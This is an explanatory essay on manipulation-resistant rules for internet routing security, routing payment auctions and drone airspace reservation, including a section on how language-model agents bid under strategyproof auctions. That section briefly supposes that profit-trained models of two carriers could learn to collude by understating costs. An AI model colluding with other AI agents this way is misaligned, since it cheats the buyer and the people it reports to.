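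Other engineers disagreed about the facts. Gilmore (2011) looked at well over half of the carriers that buy no transit and found that they preferred customer routes, though he checked only a small number of customers. Bush (2011) held to his claim. Bicknell (2011) objected to the whole approach, arguing that a security upgrade that shifts traffic from one company to another changes the system it is supposed to protect.

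In the reply, written with Schapira, Goldberg concedes that the contract rules have exceptions and that the model cannot predict adoption. But the argument depends only on most providers earning some of their income from customer traffic. Goldberg and Schapira see falling prices as a sign of fierce competition for that traffic, whereas Bush thought they meant it was hardly worth having. The researchers had also tested maps with extra peering links, and cases in which the content companies sent up to half of all traffic.

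Cloudflare's later findings on the ORIGIN field support Goldberg and Schapira on this point, since at least some of the largest carriers appear to want more traffic. But the findings do not show that a 5% gain would pay for new equipment. The simulated chain reaction remains untested because it depended on early adopters and, according to Router Jockey, nobody deployed BGPsec.

### What operators have adopted

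Operators have instead adopted checks that need less cooperation. With origin validation, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Five regional registries run the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which holds these records. Other networks can then reject any announcement that contradicts a record.

In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes matched a record, 2.0% contradicted one and 37.7% had none, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region. For IPv6, 60.9% matched. Both matching shares had risen by six or seven percentage points in a year. Records first covered a majority of IPv4 routes in May 2024, according to Madory's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* reports that records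 covered 67% of all address blocks in July 2026.

Rejecting bad routes is less common. According to slides from an APNIC conference, the rate in early 2026 was 26.6% worldwide, 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in APNIC's region.

Differences in private benefit probably explain much of this gap. A record protects the addresses of the operator that publishes it, and publishing can be quick. Kentik, a network monitoring company, reports that China covered the vast majority of its routes within weeks. Rejecting bad routes also protects other operators' addresses, and networks further along benefit without doing anything. Chung (2026) notes that a network whose provider rejects bad routes may never receive some of them, which also makes it hard to measure which networks reject bad routes themselves.

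Rejecting invalid routes can also put an operator at a disadvantage. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* traces more than 96% of the IPv4 address blocks with invalid routes to misconfigurations. An operator that rejects these routes therefore mostly refuses routes from honest networks that made a mistake. Its customers may lose access to some of those networks, while a rival that accepts every route can still deliver the traffic.

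A newer check, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), covers part of the path. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, and other networks check whether routes are consistent with these lists. In slides for network operators, Bruijnzeels (2026) says to publish a list to protect your own network and to help others. He advises against it for operators who are unsure who their providers are or cannot keep the list current. A network that forgets to list a provider could lose some of its traffic once others start rejecting routes that fail the check.

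The number of networks with such a list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to a summary on the NANOG mailing list. That was only about 0.5% of all networks, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). Ipregistry put the share at 2.5% by July 2026. Three of the five registries supported the lists by then, and APNIC (2026) expected the other two to follow by the end of the year. APNIC also reported that few networks were using the lists to check routes yet.

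### Which lies the checks detect

In April 2010, a faulty router at China Telecom announced about 50,000 blocks of addresses that belonged to others, which may have sent some traffic through China. Origin validation can stop this kind of false claim, whether mistaken or dishonest, but it checks only the last network on the list. Rigler and Claessens (2026) note in *Comparative Analysis of ASPA Implementations* that origin validation cannot detect false networks in the middle of a route, or leaks. When M falsely told B that it had a direct link to D, the route still ended at D, so it would have passed validation.

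ASPA could catch that lie. Suppose M is B's customer, and D has published a list of its providers that does not include M. B sees that D never authorised M to pass its route upwards, and rejects the route. M could instead insert one of D's real providers, P, and announce M–P–D. But this route is less attractive because it is longer, and B would reject it too if P has published a provider list that leaves out M.

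ASPA also detects when a network passes a route from one of its providers to another. A network several steps further on can detect this leak even if the networks in between did not check. A separate marker on routes is also meant to prevent leaks, but Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* reports that two of the largest carriers were removing it.

A provider's lies to its own customers are harder to catch. In *ASPA*, Zhang and Herdes describe a provider that invents a peering link to D to offer its customer a short route. The lists name only providers, so nothing in them contradicts an invented link between peers.

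The table applies when the networks involved have published their records and the receiver checks them. Both ASPA and BGPsec supplement origin validation.

| Announcement | Origin validation | With ASPA | With BGPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims someone else's addresses | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Invents a link to D, sent to a provider | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Invents a peering link to D, sent to a customer | Missed | Missed | Detected |
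| Passes one provider's route to another | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Names one real route while packets take another | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row shows the false route that M announced to C to win its traffic. To detect it, C would have to trace the path its packets actually take. If M can recognise the test packets, it can send them along the route it announced and send everything else through E. The test packets therefore have to look exactly like ordinary traffic, and Goldberg and colleagues note that this usually makes the overhead of testing grow with the amount of traffic. Tracing the route securely also requires every network on it, including M, to cooperate.

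## Paying operators to report their true costs

Route checks can confirm that a route exists, but not what it costs a network to carry traffic along it. Only the operator knows that cost, so a buyer who wants the cheapest route has to ask, and the operators' answers depend on how the buyer will pay them.

### Paying the asking price

Suppose a buyer needs one carrier to take its traffic across a region. One carrier can do it at a cost of 5 and a rival at a cost of 9. If the buyer picks the lower report and pays that amount, the cheaper carrier makes no profit by reporting 5. If it knows its rival's cost, it does better by reporting just under 9. But if it guesses that the rival's cost is 12 and reports 11, the rival can win with a report of 10. The job then costs 9 to carry out instead of 5.

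In a second-price auction, the buyer still picks the lowest report but pays the winner the second-lowest one. If both carriers are truthful, the cheaper one receives 9. It would also receive 9 if it reported 8, and nothing if it reported 10, so overstating can only lose it the job. Understating doesn't help either, so the rule is strategyproof. If the rival's cost were 4, the carrier could win by reporting 3, but it would receive 4 for work that costs it 5.

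The economist William Vickrey published the idea in 1961. In the version for sales, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom write in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that economists largely ignored the idea for a decade.

Kempe, Salek and Moore (2009) state the general principle in *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts*. Once the buyer has fixed how it picks the winners, it can make operators report their true costs only by paying each winner its threshold, the highest cost the winner could have reported and still won.

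### A route with two carriers

Traffic often has to cross several networks in a row. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment extends the second-price idea to this case. The buyer collects the reports, picks the path with the lowest total, and pays each carrier on it

its reported cost + (cost of the best path without it − cost of the chosen path).

Suppose carriers A and B have costs of 2 and 3 and together form the cheapest path, at 5. The only other path runs through carrier C and costs 9. Without A, the buyer would have to use C, which costs 4 more, so A receives 2 + 4 = 6. By the same reasoning, B receives 3 + 4 = 7.

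A's own report cancels out of A's payment. If A reports 4, the path's reported cost is 7, and A receives 4 + (9 − 7) = 6, as before. If A reports more than 6, the buyer switches to C and A loses its profit of 4. If A's true cost were 7, it could win the job by reporting 5, but it would receive only 6 and lose 1. The same holds for B.

A's report affects B's payment. When A reports 4, B receives 5 instead of 7. If A cares only about its own income, it has no reason to do this, but a malicious A could reduce B's income at no cost to itself.

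The buyer pays 13, more than C's cost of 9, for a service that costs A and B 5. Their path saves 4 compared with C's, but only if both carriers take part, so the rule pays each of them the full saving on top of its own cost. If the buyer refused to pay more than 9, A and B could keep the job only by overstating their costs, for example as 4 and 5, until their path appeared to cost as much as C's, so the incentive to exaggerate would return.

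### Computing the payments over BGP

In *A BGP-based Mechanism for Lowest-Cost Routing*, Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2002) designed such payments for the whole internet. Each network declares a single per-packet cost for carrying other networks' traffic. They prove that if traffic always takes the cheapest routes and networks that carry none of it are paid nothing, only VCG payments are strategyproof.

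The payment for carrying a packet depends on where the packet starts and ends. In one example, network D carries packets to network Z at a cost of 1. It receives 3 for a packet from X, whose best detour around D costs 2 more than its usual route. It receives 9 for a packet from Y, whose best detour costs 8 more.

The internet has no central office that all operators would trust to calculate these prices, so the networks do it themselves. Their BGP messages already describe routes, and the extension adds the declared cost of each network on the route and the sender's latest price estimates. Every estimate starts at infinity. When a neighbour's message reveals a cheaper route that avoids a carrier, a network lowers its estimate of that carrier's price and passes on the new figure. For example, X learns from a neighbour that it can reach Z without D at a cost of 5. It subtracts the 3 that its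 usual route costs and adds D's cost of 1 to get D's price of 3.

On a map of the internet from that time, the prices would have settled within about 11 rounds of messages, compared with 8 for the routes alone. Each network then counts the packets it sends and adds up what it owes each carrier.

The networks that pay and receive the prices also calculate them, so an operator could declare its true cost and then run altered software that lowers its debts or raises its income. Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a modified protocol could make all such cheating detectable if every network signed its messages and checked its neighbours' signatures. This would require a system of cryptographic keys, which they had hoped to avoid. BGPsec needs similar signatures, and operators have not deployed it.

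### Bills that grow with the number of carriers

The buyer pays more premiums when the chosen path has more carriers. In an example from *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009), one path consists of n links that cost nothing, and the other is a single link that costs 1. Under VCG, the buyer pays 1 to each of the n links, for a total of 10 when there are ten links, although the other path costs only 1.

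The buyer can pay far more than the cheapest path costs even when the next best path is only slightly more expensive, as Archer and Tardos observed in *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002). Suppose 50 carriers form a path that costs 100, and the next best path costs 110. Each carrier receives its own cost plus the 10 difference between the paths, so the buyer pays 600. *First-Price Path Auctions* reports that later work extended this worst-case problem to every truthful payment rule.

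One reply is that the premium is a transfer. *Beyond VCG* points out that money paid above cost counts the same toward total welfare whether the buyer or the carriers hold it. The traffic still takes the cheapest path, so no resources are wasted. But the buyer still has to pay the premium, and may decide not to take part.

The worst cases may be rare. Feigenbaum and colleagues calculated the prices for 5,773 real networks, assuming each had a cost of 1 and traffic was equal between all pairs. The average price was 1.44 and the highest was 9. In 64% of cases the price was exactly 1, meaning an equally cheap detour existed. They expected similar results with unequal costs but did not test this. They also conjectured that very high prices would not last, because other networks would build links to capture some of the income.

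The buyer can also limit overpayment by sometimes accepting a path that isn't the cheapest. Kempe and colleagues multiply each report by a factor that depends on the shape of the network, then apply VCG to the adjusted reports. The largest overpayment under their rule is within a constant factor of the lowest that any truthful rule can achieve.

### Carriers that coordinate their reports

The guarantee only covers a carrier that misreports alone. In the example, A receives 9 minus B's report, so A gains whenever B reports less. B loses nothing by doing so, because its payment does not depend on its own report. If both report 0, each receives 9 and the buyer pays 18. Neither can gain by switching back to its true cost, so they don't need to enforce the agreement.

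C can also help A and B by reporting 12 instead of 9, which earns each of them 3 more. C loses nothing, since the buyer was not going to use it anyway, and A and B can secretly pay it a share of the gain.

*Bidder collusion* (2006) calls collusion probably the most serious practical threat to auction revenue. Klemperer (2002) recommends stronger competition policy, and suggests ending an open ascending auction with a round of sealed bids. Sealed bids help when a member of the ring would profit from secretly breaking the agreement, but they would do little to stop A and B, because neither would profit from breaking theirs. Paying carriers what they ask would stop this scheme, because a carrier that reported a cost of 0 would be paid 0, but carriers would then overstate their costs again.

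### One owner under several names

A carrier can also increase its payment by posing as more than one carrier. Suppose A poses as two carriers in a row, each with a cost of 1. If either were missing, the buyer would have to use C, so each receives 1 + 4 = 5, and A collects 10 instead of 6. Similarly, a company that owns both A and B would receive 9 if it disclosed this and 13 if it registered them as separate businesses.

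| Reports | A receives | B receives | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| A and B both report 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| C reports 12 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| A poses as two carriers | 10 | 7 | 17 |

*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) cites a result that no rule can remove the gain from false names and still always pick the cheapest path. It proposes two rules that don't always pick the cheapest path. The first doubles a path's reported cost once for each carrier after the first. The path through A and B then counts as 10 and C's as 9, so the buyer picks C and pays it 10, its threshold. A can't gain by posing as two carriers, because its path would then have three carriers and count as 20. The buyer pays 3 less than under VCG, but the true cost of the job rises from 5 to 9.

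On long routes, the doubling can make payments grow exponentially with the number of carriers. Iwasaki and colleagues prove that no rule immune to false names does much better in the worst case. The first rule also assumes that each owner has only one link. The second rule allows owners to have several, but the buyer must set a maximum in advance and buys nothing if every path's cost plus a penalty exceeds that maximum.

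The party that runs the auction can also use false names. A buyer could invent a rival path with a cost of 6, which would cut A's payment to 3 and B's to 4. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024), in *Shill-Proof Auctions*, study the equivalent trick in sales, where a seller poses as a bidder to raise the price. They find that the Dutch auction, with a suitable minimum price, is the only revenue-maximising auction in which even a seller who knows every bidder's value gains nothing from false bids. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. The winner pays that price, so it has a reason to wait until the price is below its true value. Bidders who distrust the auctioneer may prefer this format, but it does not reward them for revealing the most they would pay.

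### Limited budgets and complicated preferences

Suppose carrying the traffic is worth 10 to the buyer. The job is worth doing, since it costs 5, but the VCG payments total 13, so someone has to cover the missing 3. Charging the carriers for it based on their reports would give them a new reason to misreport. The second rule from Iwasaki and colleagues partly solves this, because the buyer never pays more than its maximum, which it could set at 10. The buyer would then sometimes go without a route that was worth buying. In simulations on random networks, the total benefit came fairly close to the best possible when the maximum was well chosen.

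All these rules also require operators to express their costs as numbers. Feigenbaum and colleagues concede that some costs of carrying traffic are administrative and do not depend on the number of packets. Many networks don't choose the cheapest route, and most limit whose traffic they carry. An operator that cared about the whole route would have to put a value on every possible route, and there are almost ten million of them with just ten intermediate networks, all connected to each other and to both ends. The result by Levin, Schapira and Zohar doesn't require this, because under BGP an operator only has to choose among the routes its neighbours offer.

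### Truthful reports from language models

If an operator leaves the reporting to a language model, the model may still have to work out that honesty is the best strategy under a strategyproof rule, or at least act as if it had. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested this in second-price auctions with three bidders, each of whom valued the item at between $0 and $49. The first four models tested were older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their average bids were between $0.50 and $5.30 below the true value. Most often they planned to bid slightly less than the item was worth to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. People, by contrast, tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, according to *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025).

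The older models did better in an ascending auction, where the price rises and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. Their average underbid shrank to between $0.10 and $1.20. In the sealed auction, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.29 when the prompt explained what happens after a winning and a losing bid. It fell to $1.95 when the prompt said only that a bid determines whether the bidder wins and does not set the price. Both gains narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for all twenty prompts tested. Asking the models to think about the other bidders made their bids worse.

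Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had an average error of 3 cents. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it mistook the auction for another kind and correctly derived the best bid for that kind. The new wording did not affect GPT-5.

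Small models can differ just as sharply under the same auction rule. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the winning bid was truthful in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout but in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. The right bidder won every auction with both models. But in a route auction, small errors in reported costs can matter even when the buyer picks the right path, because A's report changes how much B is paid.

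*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) examines what happens as rules become more complex, using markets without money. Five agents ranked five employers or schools, and a fixed rule assigned the places. The models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the simplest rule, each agent in a random order receives its favourite remaining place, and 99–100% of rankings were truthful.

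Under deferred acceptance, each place provisionally keeps its preferred applicant, and rejected applicants move on to their next choice. Truthful reporting is again the best strategy. In two settings taken from an experiment with people, the models were truthful 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for the people.

A third strategyproof rule, top trading cycles, lets applicants exchange their priority at different places in closed loops. Gemini's rate of truthful reporting under this rule was mostly between 70% and 90%. Gemini was generally more truthful under a variant of deferred acceptance that is not strategyproof, while GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under top trading cycles. The theoretical guarantee therefore mattered less for Gemini than some other feature of the rules, probably their complexity. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents that misreported had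 misunderstood the rules or overthought them. Agents were also somewhat less truthful in a job market than in school admissions.

The models did respond to incentives. Under a rule that makes each acceptance final immediately, a false ranking can win a better place, and the models often submitted one and succeeded. They also sometimes recognised a rule from its description and recalled the textbook advice about it. They may do worse under a rule that rarely appears in their training texts, and VCG payments for routes are less familiar and harder to follow than picking in turn.

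Training could make up for some of this. Bargaining models became less honest when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained them for profit. Under a strategyproof rule, the same training should push a model towards reporting its true costs, unless the models of two carriers on the same path learn to raise each other's payments by understating their costs.

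## Drone owners and the reservation of airspace

Unlike a carrier in a route auction, which has to report a cost, a drone operator that wants airspace usually reports only a place and a time. Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021) note in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* that most proposals for managing drone traffic let operators reserve airspace and cancel reservations for free. Low-altitude airspace was not yet congested when they wrote, but once several companies want the same airspace at the same time, a company can use free reservations to keep the others out.

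### From flight plan to take-off

A drone's flight plan lists one or more blocks of air, each with a start and an end time. UTM has no human controllers to approve these plans. Service providers exchange them through a shared directory instead, in a process that Jessen (2025) describes in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*:

1. The operator sends its plan to its service provider.
2. The provider asks the directory which other plans touch the same air, and gets the details from the providers that hold them.
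3. It checks whether any of the blocks overlap in both space and time.
4. If none do, it registers the plan with the directory. If some do, the operator has to change the plan or give it up.

The directory accepts a plan only if the provider has checked it against the latest version of every nearby plan. If another plan enters the directory during the check, the provider has to start again. Contested airspace therefore goes to the first plan that a provider registers, even if another operator filed earlier.

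Jessen simulated two providers and 40 flights that all had to replan because of a sudden airspace restriction. When the 40 new plans arrived within 30 seconds, they kept making each other's checks out of date, and the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds. In the same scenario, a drone already in the air that could not keep to its plan had 60 seconds to get a new one approved before it had to declare a problem and perhaps land early, so the check could use up nearly half of that time.

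The rush also favored providers with fast connections. One flight always lost its place under normal conditions, but kept it more often as Jessen slowed down the rival provider's link to the directory. A provider could therefore win airspace for its customers by moving its computers closer to the directory, which would cost money without creating any more airspace.

### The rules in the United States and Europe

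American drone pilots generally have to keep their aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants an exception. A proposed rule called Part 108 would make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. The rule would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025).

The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months from then to issue the final rule. The White House office that reviews regulations received the final text on 10 July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*) but had not finished its review by the 7 December deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The provisions could still change.

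Under the proposal, most operators would have to use a data service provider to keep their drones apart from others. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that these providers would look for potential collisions and monitor whether drones keep to their plans. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* says that providers would need FAA certification under separate rules, Part 146, and authorisation for each service. A 2024 law also directs the FAA to set up procedures for approving outside suppliers of drone traffic management, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025).

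FLYING reports that operators could also act as their own providers. A large delivery company could then run the software that receives its rivals' plans. To check for conflicts, the software needs the times and locations of a rival's flights, which also show which districts the rival serves.

The FAA's proposal would also normally give drones right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Even without broadcasting, crewed aircraft would keep priority near airports, in some busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, pilots who don't broadcast would have to yield to drones, which gives them a self-interested reason to share information that makes everyone safer. The rule was contentious enough for the FAA to reopen public comments on it in January 2026.

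None of this determines which drone should get priority when two operators want the same airspace. *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model*, a 2025 report for the FAA by the non-profit research organisation CNA, describes guidance on priorities as still pending. Operators at a site in Dallas already share plans, but they resolve conflicts manually, case by case.

Under the EU's 2021 U-space regulation, flights of equal priority reserve airspace on a first-come-first-served basis. The regulation has applied since January 2023 in airspace that member states designate.

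### Booking early and booking often

Suppose a surveyor values a noon slot above a city block at 10, and a courier with an urgent delivery values it at 60. The surveyor books the slot a week ahead. The courier gets its order at 11:30 and finds the slot taken, so the slot produces a value of 10 instead of 60.

The loss is larger if the surveyor could also have worked at two o'clock, for a value of 9. The two flights together could then have been worth 69, so the noon booking wastes 59, even though nobody has lied or tried to cheat. First-come-first-served cannot find the better arrangement because it uses no information about what a flight is worth or whether it could move to another time.

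Free cancellation gives operators another reason to book airspace they will probably not use. Suppose the courier expects one lunch order, worth 40, which is equally likely to need any of four half-hour slots between noon and two. If it books one slot, it has a one in four chance of delivering, so the booking is worth 10 on average. If it books all four, it can always deliver and earns 40. It then cancels the three slots it doesn't need, when it is too late for anyone else to plan a flight in them.

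Suppose each slot would have been worth 15 to other operators if they could have booked it in advance. The courier's four bookings then bring it 40 and deprive the others of 60. A second courier has the same incentive, and can get the slots only by booking before the first. Seuken and colleagues conclude that in congested airspace, any strategic operator should reserve as much as it can, as early as possible.

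The race to file first favours operators that know their plans early. A wedding photographer knows the date months ahead, whereas a restaurant's courier learns of an order minutes before take-off. Some of the regulators and companies that Seuken and colleagues interviewed still consider the rule fair, because everyone has the same chance to be first. But the courier can file before an order is placed only by reserving airspace it may not need.

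### Reservations that block a rival

A company can also reserve airspace mainly to keep a rival from using it. Suppose it reserves ten departure slots next to a rival's depot. The rival loses ten deliveries, and four of the customers order from the company instead, which earns it 2 on each order. If booking and cancelling are free, the company gains 8. A charge of 1 per slot would turn that gain into a loss of 2, though the company might still accept the loss if it hoped to drive the rival out of the city.

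Seuken and colleagues describe a version in which an operator sends its drones on costly detours to fill part of the airspace, and say similar behaviour has occurred in crewed aviation. They call such operators spiteful. But in the depot example, self-interest is enough of a motive, because the company gets some of the customers its rival can no longer serve.

An operator that flies can still block others by reserving more airspace than it needs. In CNA's tests for its report, the corridors reserved for small multi-rotor drones were 600 feet wide, while a fixed-wing aircraft needed 1,500 feet because it could not turn as tightly. A company that needed only 600 feet could request 1,500 by claiming that its aircraft could not turn tightly either. Monitoring can detect a drone that leaves its reserved airspace, but it would not flag one that stays inside an oversized reservation, because that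 drone is following its plan.

European regulators expected some operators to game the system, and planned to collect data, look for manipulation and then correct the rules. Seuken and colleagues doubt that this will work. They compare it to school admissions in cities where parents do best if they rank first a school likely to accept their child. In the records, most children get their first choice, even though many parents wanted another school. Similarly, if couriers stop requesting airspace they expect to be taken, the share of approved requests rises and the system appears to work well.

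### Priorities and lotteries over Alaska

In July 2025, CNA and its partners tested other ways to settle conflicts at a research range near Fairbanks, Alaska. They sorted flights into four priority levels, from lowest to highest: package deliveries, routine inspections, urgent public missions and emergencies. A flight displaced those with lower priority, even if they had filed first. The software resolved every conflict by delaying a flight rather than changing its altitude.

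For most of the trial, the pilots followed a script. On the last day they chose when to file their plans and fly, and all of them tried to go as early as possible. Higher-priority flights kept displacing those of the commercial pilot, who finally combined several deliveries into one flight that left its reserved airspace. This was one frustrated pilot at a test range, with no commercial rival or money at stake, but it suggests that operators may deviate from their plans when the rules leave them no practical way to finish their work.

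Operators in this system declared the priority of their own flights, so they had a reason to exaggerate it, like the car that flags itself as an ambulance at a junction. CNA mentions in passing that the software could handle unplanned changes, such as raising a flight's priority to "emergency" so it could leave immediately.

In a scenario with 20 flights, the average delay was 32 minutes in a simulation without priorities and 11 minutes in the live test with them. Each live test covered a single set of flights, so CNA also simulated up to 250 flights a day, 50 times for each set of rules. At 250 flights a day, about 93% of flights had the lowest priority.

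Prioritizing flights cut cancellations of high-priority flights by 91% but hurt low-priority flights. Across all flights, the share rescheduled fell by 20%, while the share cancelled rose by 16%. CNA defined the airspace as full when half of all flights were cancelled, and found that this happened with between 100 and 250 flights a day.

The researchers also split longer flights into three reservations, for the trip out, the task and the trip back. Other drones could then use the route while the first was working at its destination. Under first-come-first-served, this cut the share of cancelled flights by 35% but raised the share of rescheduled flights by 63%. Smaller reservations also leave less room for the padding that monitoring cannot detect.

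An hourly lottery had the largest effect on cancellations. Shortly before each hour, the software randomly ordered the coming hour's flights within each priority level and scheduled them in that order. The share of cancelled flights was 84% lower than with first-come-first-served, but the share of rescheduled flights was 86% higher. CNA contradicts the second figure in its list of lessons learned, where it writes that the lottery also reduced rescheduling.

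The lottery does better because it prevents one delay from causing others. Under first-come-first-served with priorities, an urgent flight can push back a delivery, which then conflicts with another delivery and pushes that back too. The lottery protects every flight already scheduled for the current hour. Pilots preferred it because changes to their flights came at predictable times. They also wanted to see other operators' plans so they could work around them or at least understand why their own had changed.

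The same protection delays emergency flights. Anyone who files a flight for the current hour must wait until the next one, and the emergency flights in CNA's simulation were filed only 15 minutes ahead. If emergencies are spread evenly over the hour, about three quarters of these flights would be delayed, and the delayed flights would wait more than 20 minutes on average. CNA suggests studying a mixed system that schedules emergency flights as soon as they are filed and uses the lottery for everything else.

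A lottery also removes the advantage of filing weeks ahead, since every flight filed before the draw has the same chance. But it rewards operators that enter more than once. With one entry each, two rivals have an even chance of going first. If one of them files five plans for the same slot and cancels the four it doesn't need, its chance rises to five in six.

### Limits, fees and auctions

The simplest remedy for hoarding is to limit the number of reservations each operator can hold. But a delivery company may need thousands of flights a day and a hobbyist one a month, so a single limit would either stop the company from working or leave the hobbyist free to hoard. A higher limit for larger fleets encourages companies to register drones they don't need, and a limit per company encourages them to split into several companies.

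A cancellation fee makes speculative bookings expensive. Each of the courier's four lunchtime bookings is worth 10 on average before any fee. The courier has a one in four chance of needing each booking and otherwise cancels it. With a fee of f, a booking is worth 10 − 0.75f, so a fee above about 13.3 makes the courier stop making them. This increases the total value to all owners when others would have got 15 from each slot. When nobody else wants the slots, the same fee makes the courier lose its delivery and benefits nobody. The right fee depends on what others would pay for the slot, which the regulator doesn't know.

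An auction can reveal this. In a second-price auction for the noon slot, the courier bids 60, wins and pays the surveyor's bid of 10. The surveyor moves to two o'clock, when the airspace is available. A company that wants the noon slot only to block the courier would have to outbid the courier and pay 60. Seuken and colleagues argue that payments should be no higher than needed to make honesty worthwhile, and could be zero where there is no congestion.

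Many of the people Seuken and colleagues interviewed worried that rich companies would buy up the airspace. The researchers reply that such a company need not value each flight highly. Delivery companies often earn only cents per package, so a photographer with one valuable flight can outbid them. This argument is weaker when a company bids to hurt a competitor, because the slot's value to the company then includes the customers it expects to win.

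Auctioning airspace is also harder than auctioning a single slot, because a drone's route passes through several blocks of air and winning only some of them is useless. An operator cannot list a value for every possible route, and finding the best combination of routes for all operators can take too long even when their values are known. Collusion and bidding under false names cause the same problems as in auctions between network carriers.

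Tolls avoid bidding, because the authority sets a price and operators decide whether to pay it. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (Wu, Weitz and colleagues, 2025) simulates tolls for air taxis in Los Angeles, charged on the five routes and three landing sites with the highest demand. Over three test days, the tolls reduced the number of flights in excess of the airspace's capacity by 26–40%, and by 31–41% with a second pattern of demand.

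When unscheduled priority flights such as air ambulances appeared, congestion rose with or without tolls, but it stayed much lower with tolls. The planner that set the tolls had access to each flight's cost of delay. A real authority would have to estimate these costs from how operators respond, and a large operator might temporarily change its behaviour to influence the next toll.

### Buying air without revealing what it is worth

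An operator that bids for airspace reveals to the auctioneer, and perhaps to competitors, how much the flight matters to it. Maheshwari, Mendoza and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this disclosure in *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility*. In their system, a service provider gives every drone a budget of "air-credits", an artificial currency, and announces a price for each region of air at each time.

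Each drone's software replies with the routes it would request at those prices. The provider raises the price where too many drones request the same airspace, lowers it where there is room, and asks again. Because this can leave drones with fractions of routes, the provider then ranks the drones by how much of their preferred route they got, and each in turn takes the best whole route still available. Drones can save unspent credits, so spending credits on an unimportant flight leaves fewer for later flights.

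Operators don't see each other's routes or have to state what a flight is worth. The provider still learns which routes a drone could fly and which of them its operator prefers. It might also estimate a flight's value from the price at which the operator gives up a route, so an operator would want a provider that isn't a competitor.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested the system on 177 simulated deliveries from four warehouses around Toulouse, over about 100 minutes. With half the capacity needed to give every drone its preferred route, 35 drones never flew. In an otherwise similar auction where prices only rose, 43 drones never flew. That increased to 70 when drones in the rising-price auction bid according to profit instead of a budget of credits. With 60% of the needed capacity, every drone flew under both credit systems, while 24 never flew under profit-based bidding.

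These results assume that operators' software follows the protocol. In the simulation, each drone that took part in an auction received new credits, including drones still waiting from an earlier round. If a company could pool its drones' credits, it would gain by entering drones that had nowhere to go. More generally, Seuken and colleagues point out that operators will exaggerate their needs if credits depend on stated need, and will make unnecessary flights if credits depend on past flights. Letting operators buy extra credits would solve this problem, but would turn the system back into an auction with money.

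The table compares the rules by five criteria that Seuken and colleagues drew from their interviews. They did not score the rules, so the entries are judgements based on the arguments and simulations above.

| Rule | Efficiency | Fairness | Simplicity | Resistance to manipulation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served, free cancellation | Low, ignores value | Favours early planners | High | Low, rewards hoarding | Repeated checks in a rush |
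| Priority levels | Good for urgent flights | Deliveries bear the delays | High | Needs checks on claimed urgency | Delays can cascade |
| Limits on bookings | Less hoarding, some unused air | No limit suits all operators | High | Companies can split up | Easy |
| Cancellation fees | Good if the fee matches demand | Hard on uncertain orders | High | Misses oversized plans | Easy |
| Hourly lottery | Ignores value within a level | Early filing doesn't help | High | Rewards multiple entries | Few cancellations in simulation |
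| Air-credits | Reflects operators' preferences | Depends on who gets credits | Needs special software | Phantom flights may earn credits | Many rounds of messages |
| Auction with money | Potentially the highest | Wealth may matter | Hard to value every route | Weak against collusion | Best result hard to compute |

### What airlines gained by reporting a cancellation

A fee penalizes a drone operator for giving up reserved airspace, whereas the FAA eventually changed its rules to reward US airlines for giving up arrival slots. When bad weather reduces the number of planes an airport can land, the FAA holds flights on the ground and assigns each an arrival slot. Under its older rules, it assigned slots in the order of the arrival times airlines currently expected. An airline that reported a late flight could get an even later slot, and one that reported a cancellation could lose the slot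 to a rival. Airlines therefore had a reason to conceal cancellations, and slots could go unused while other planes waited.

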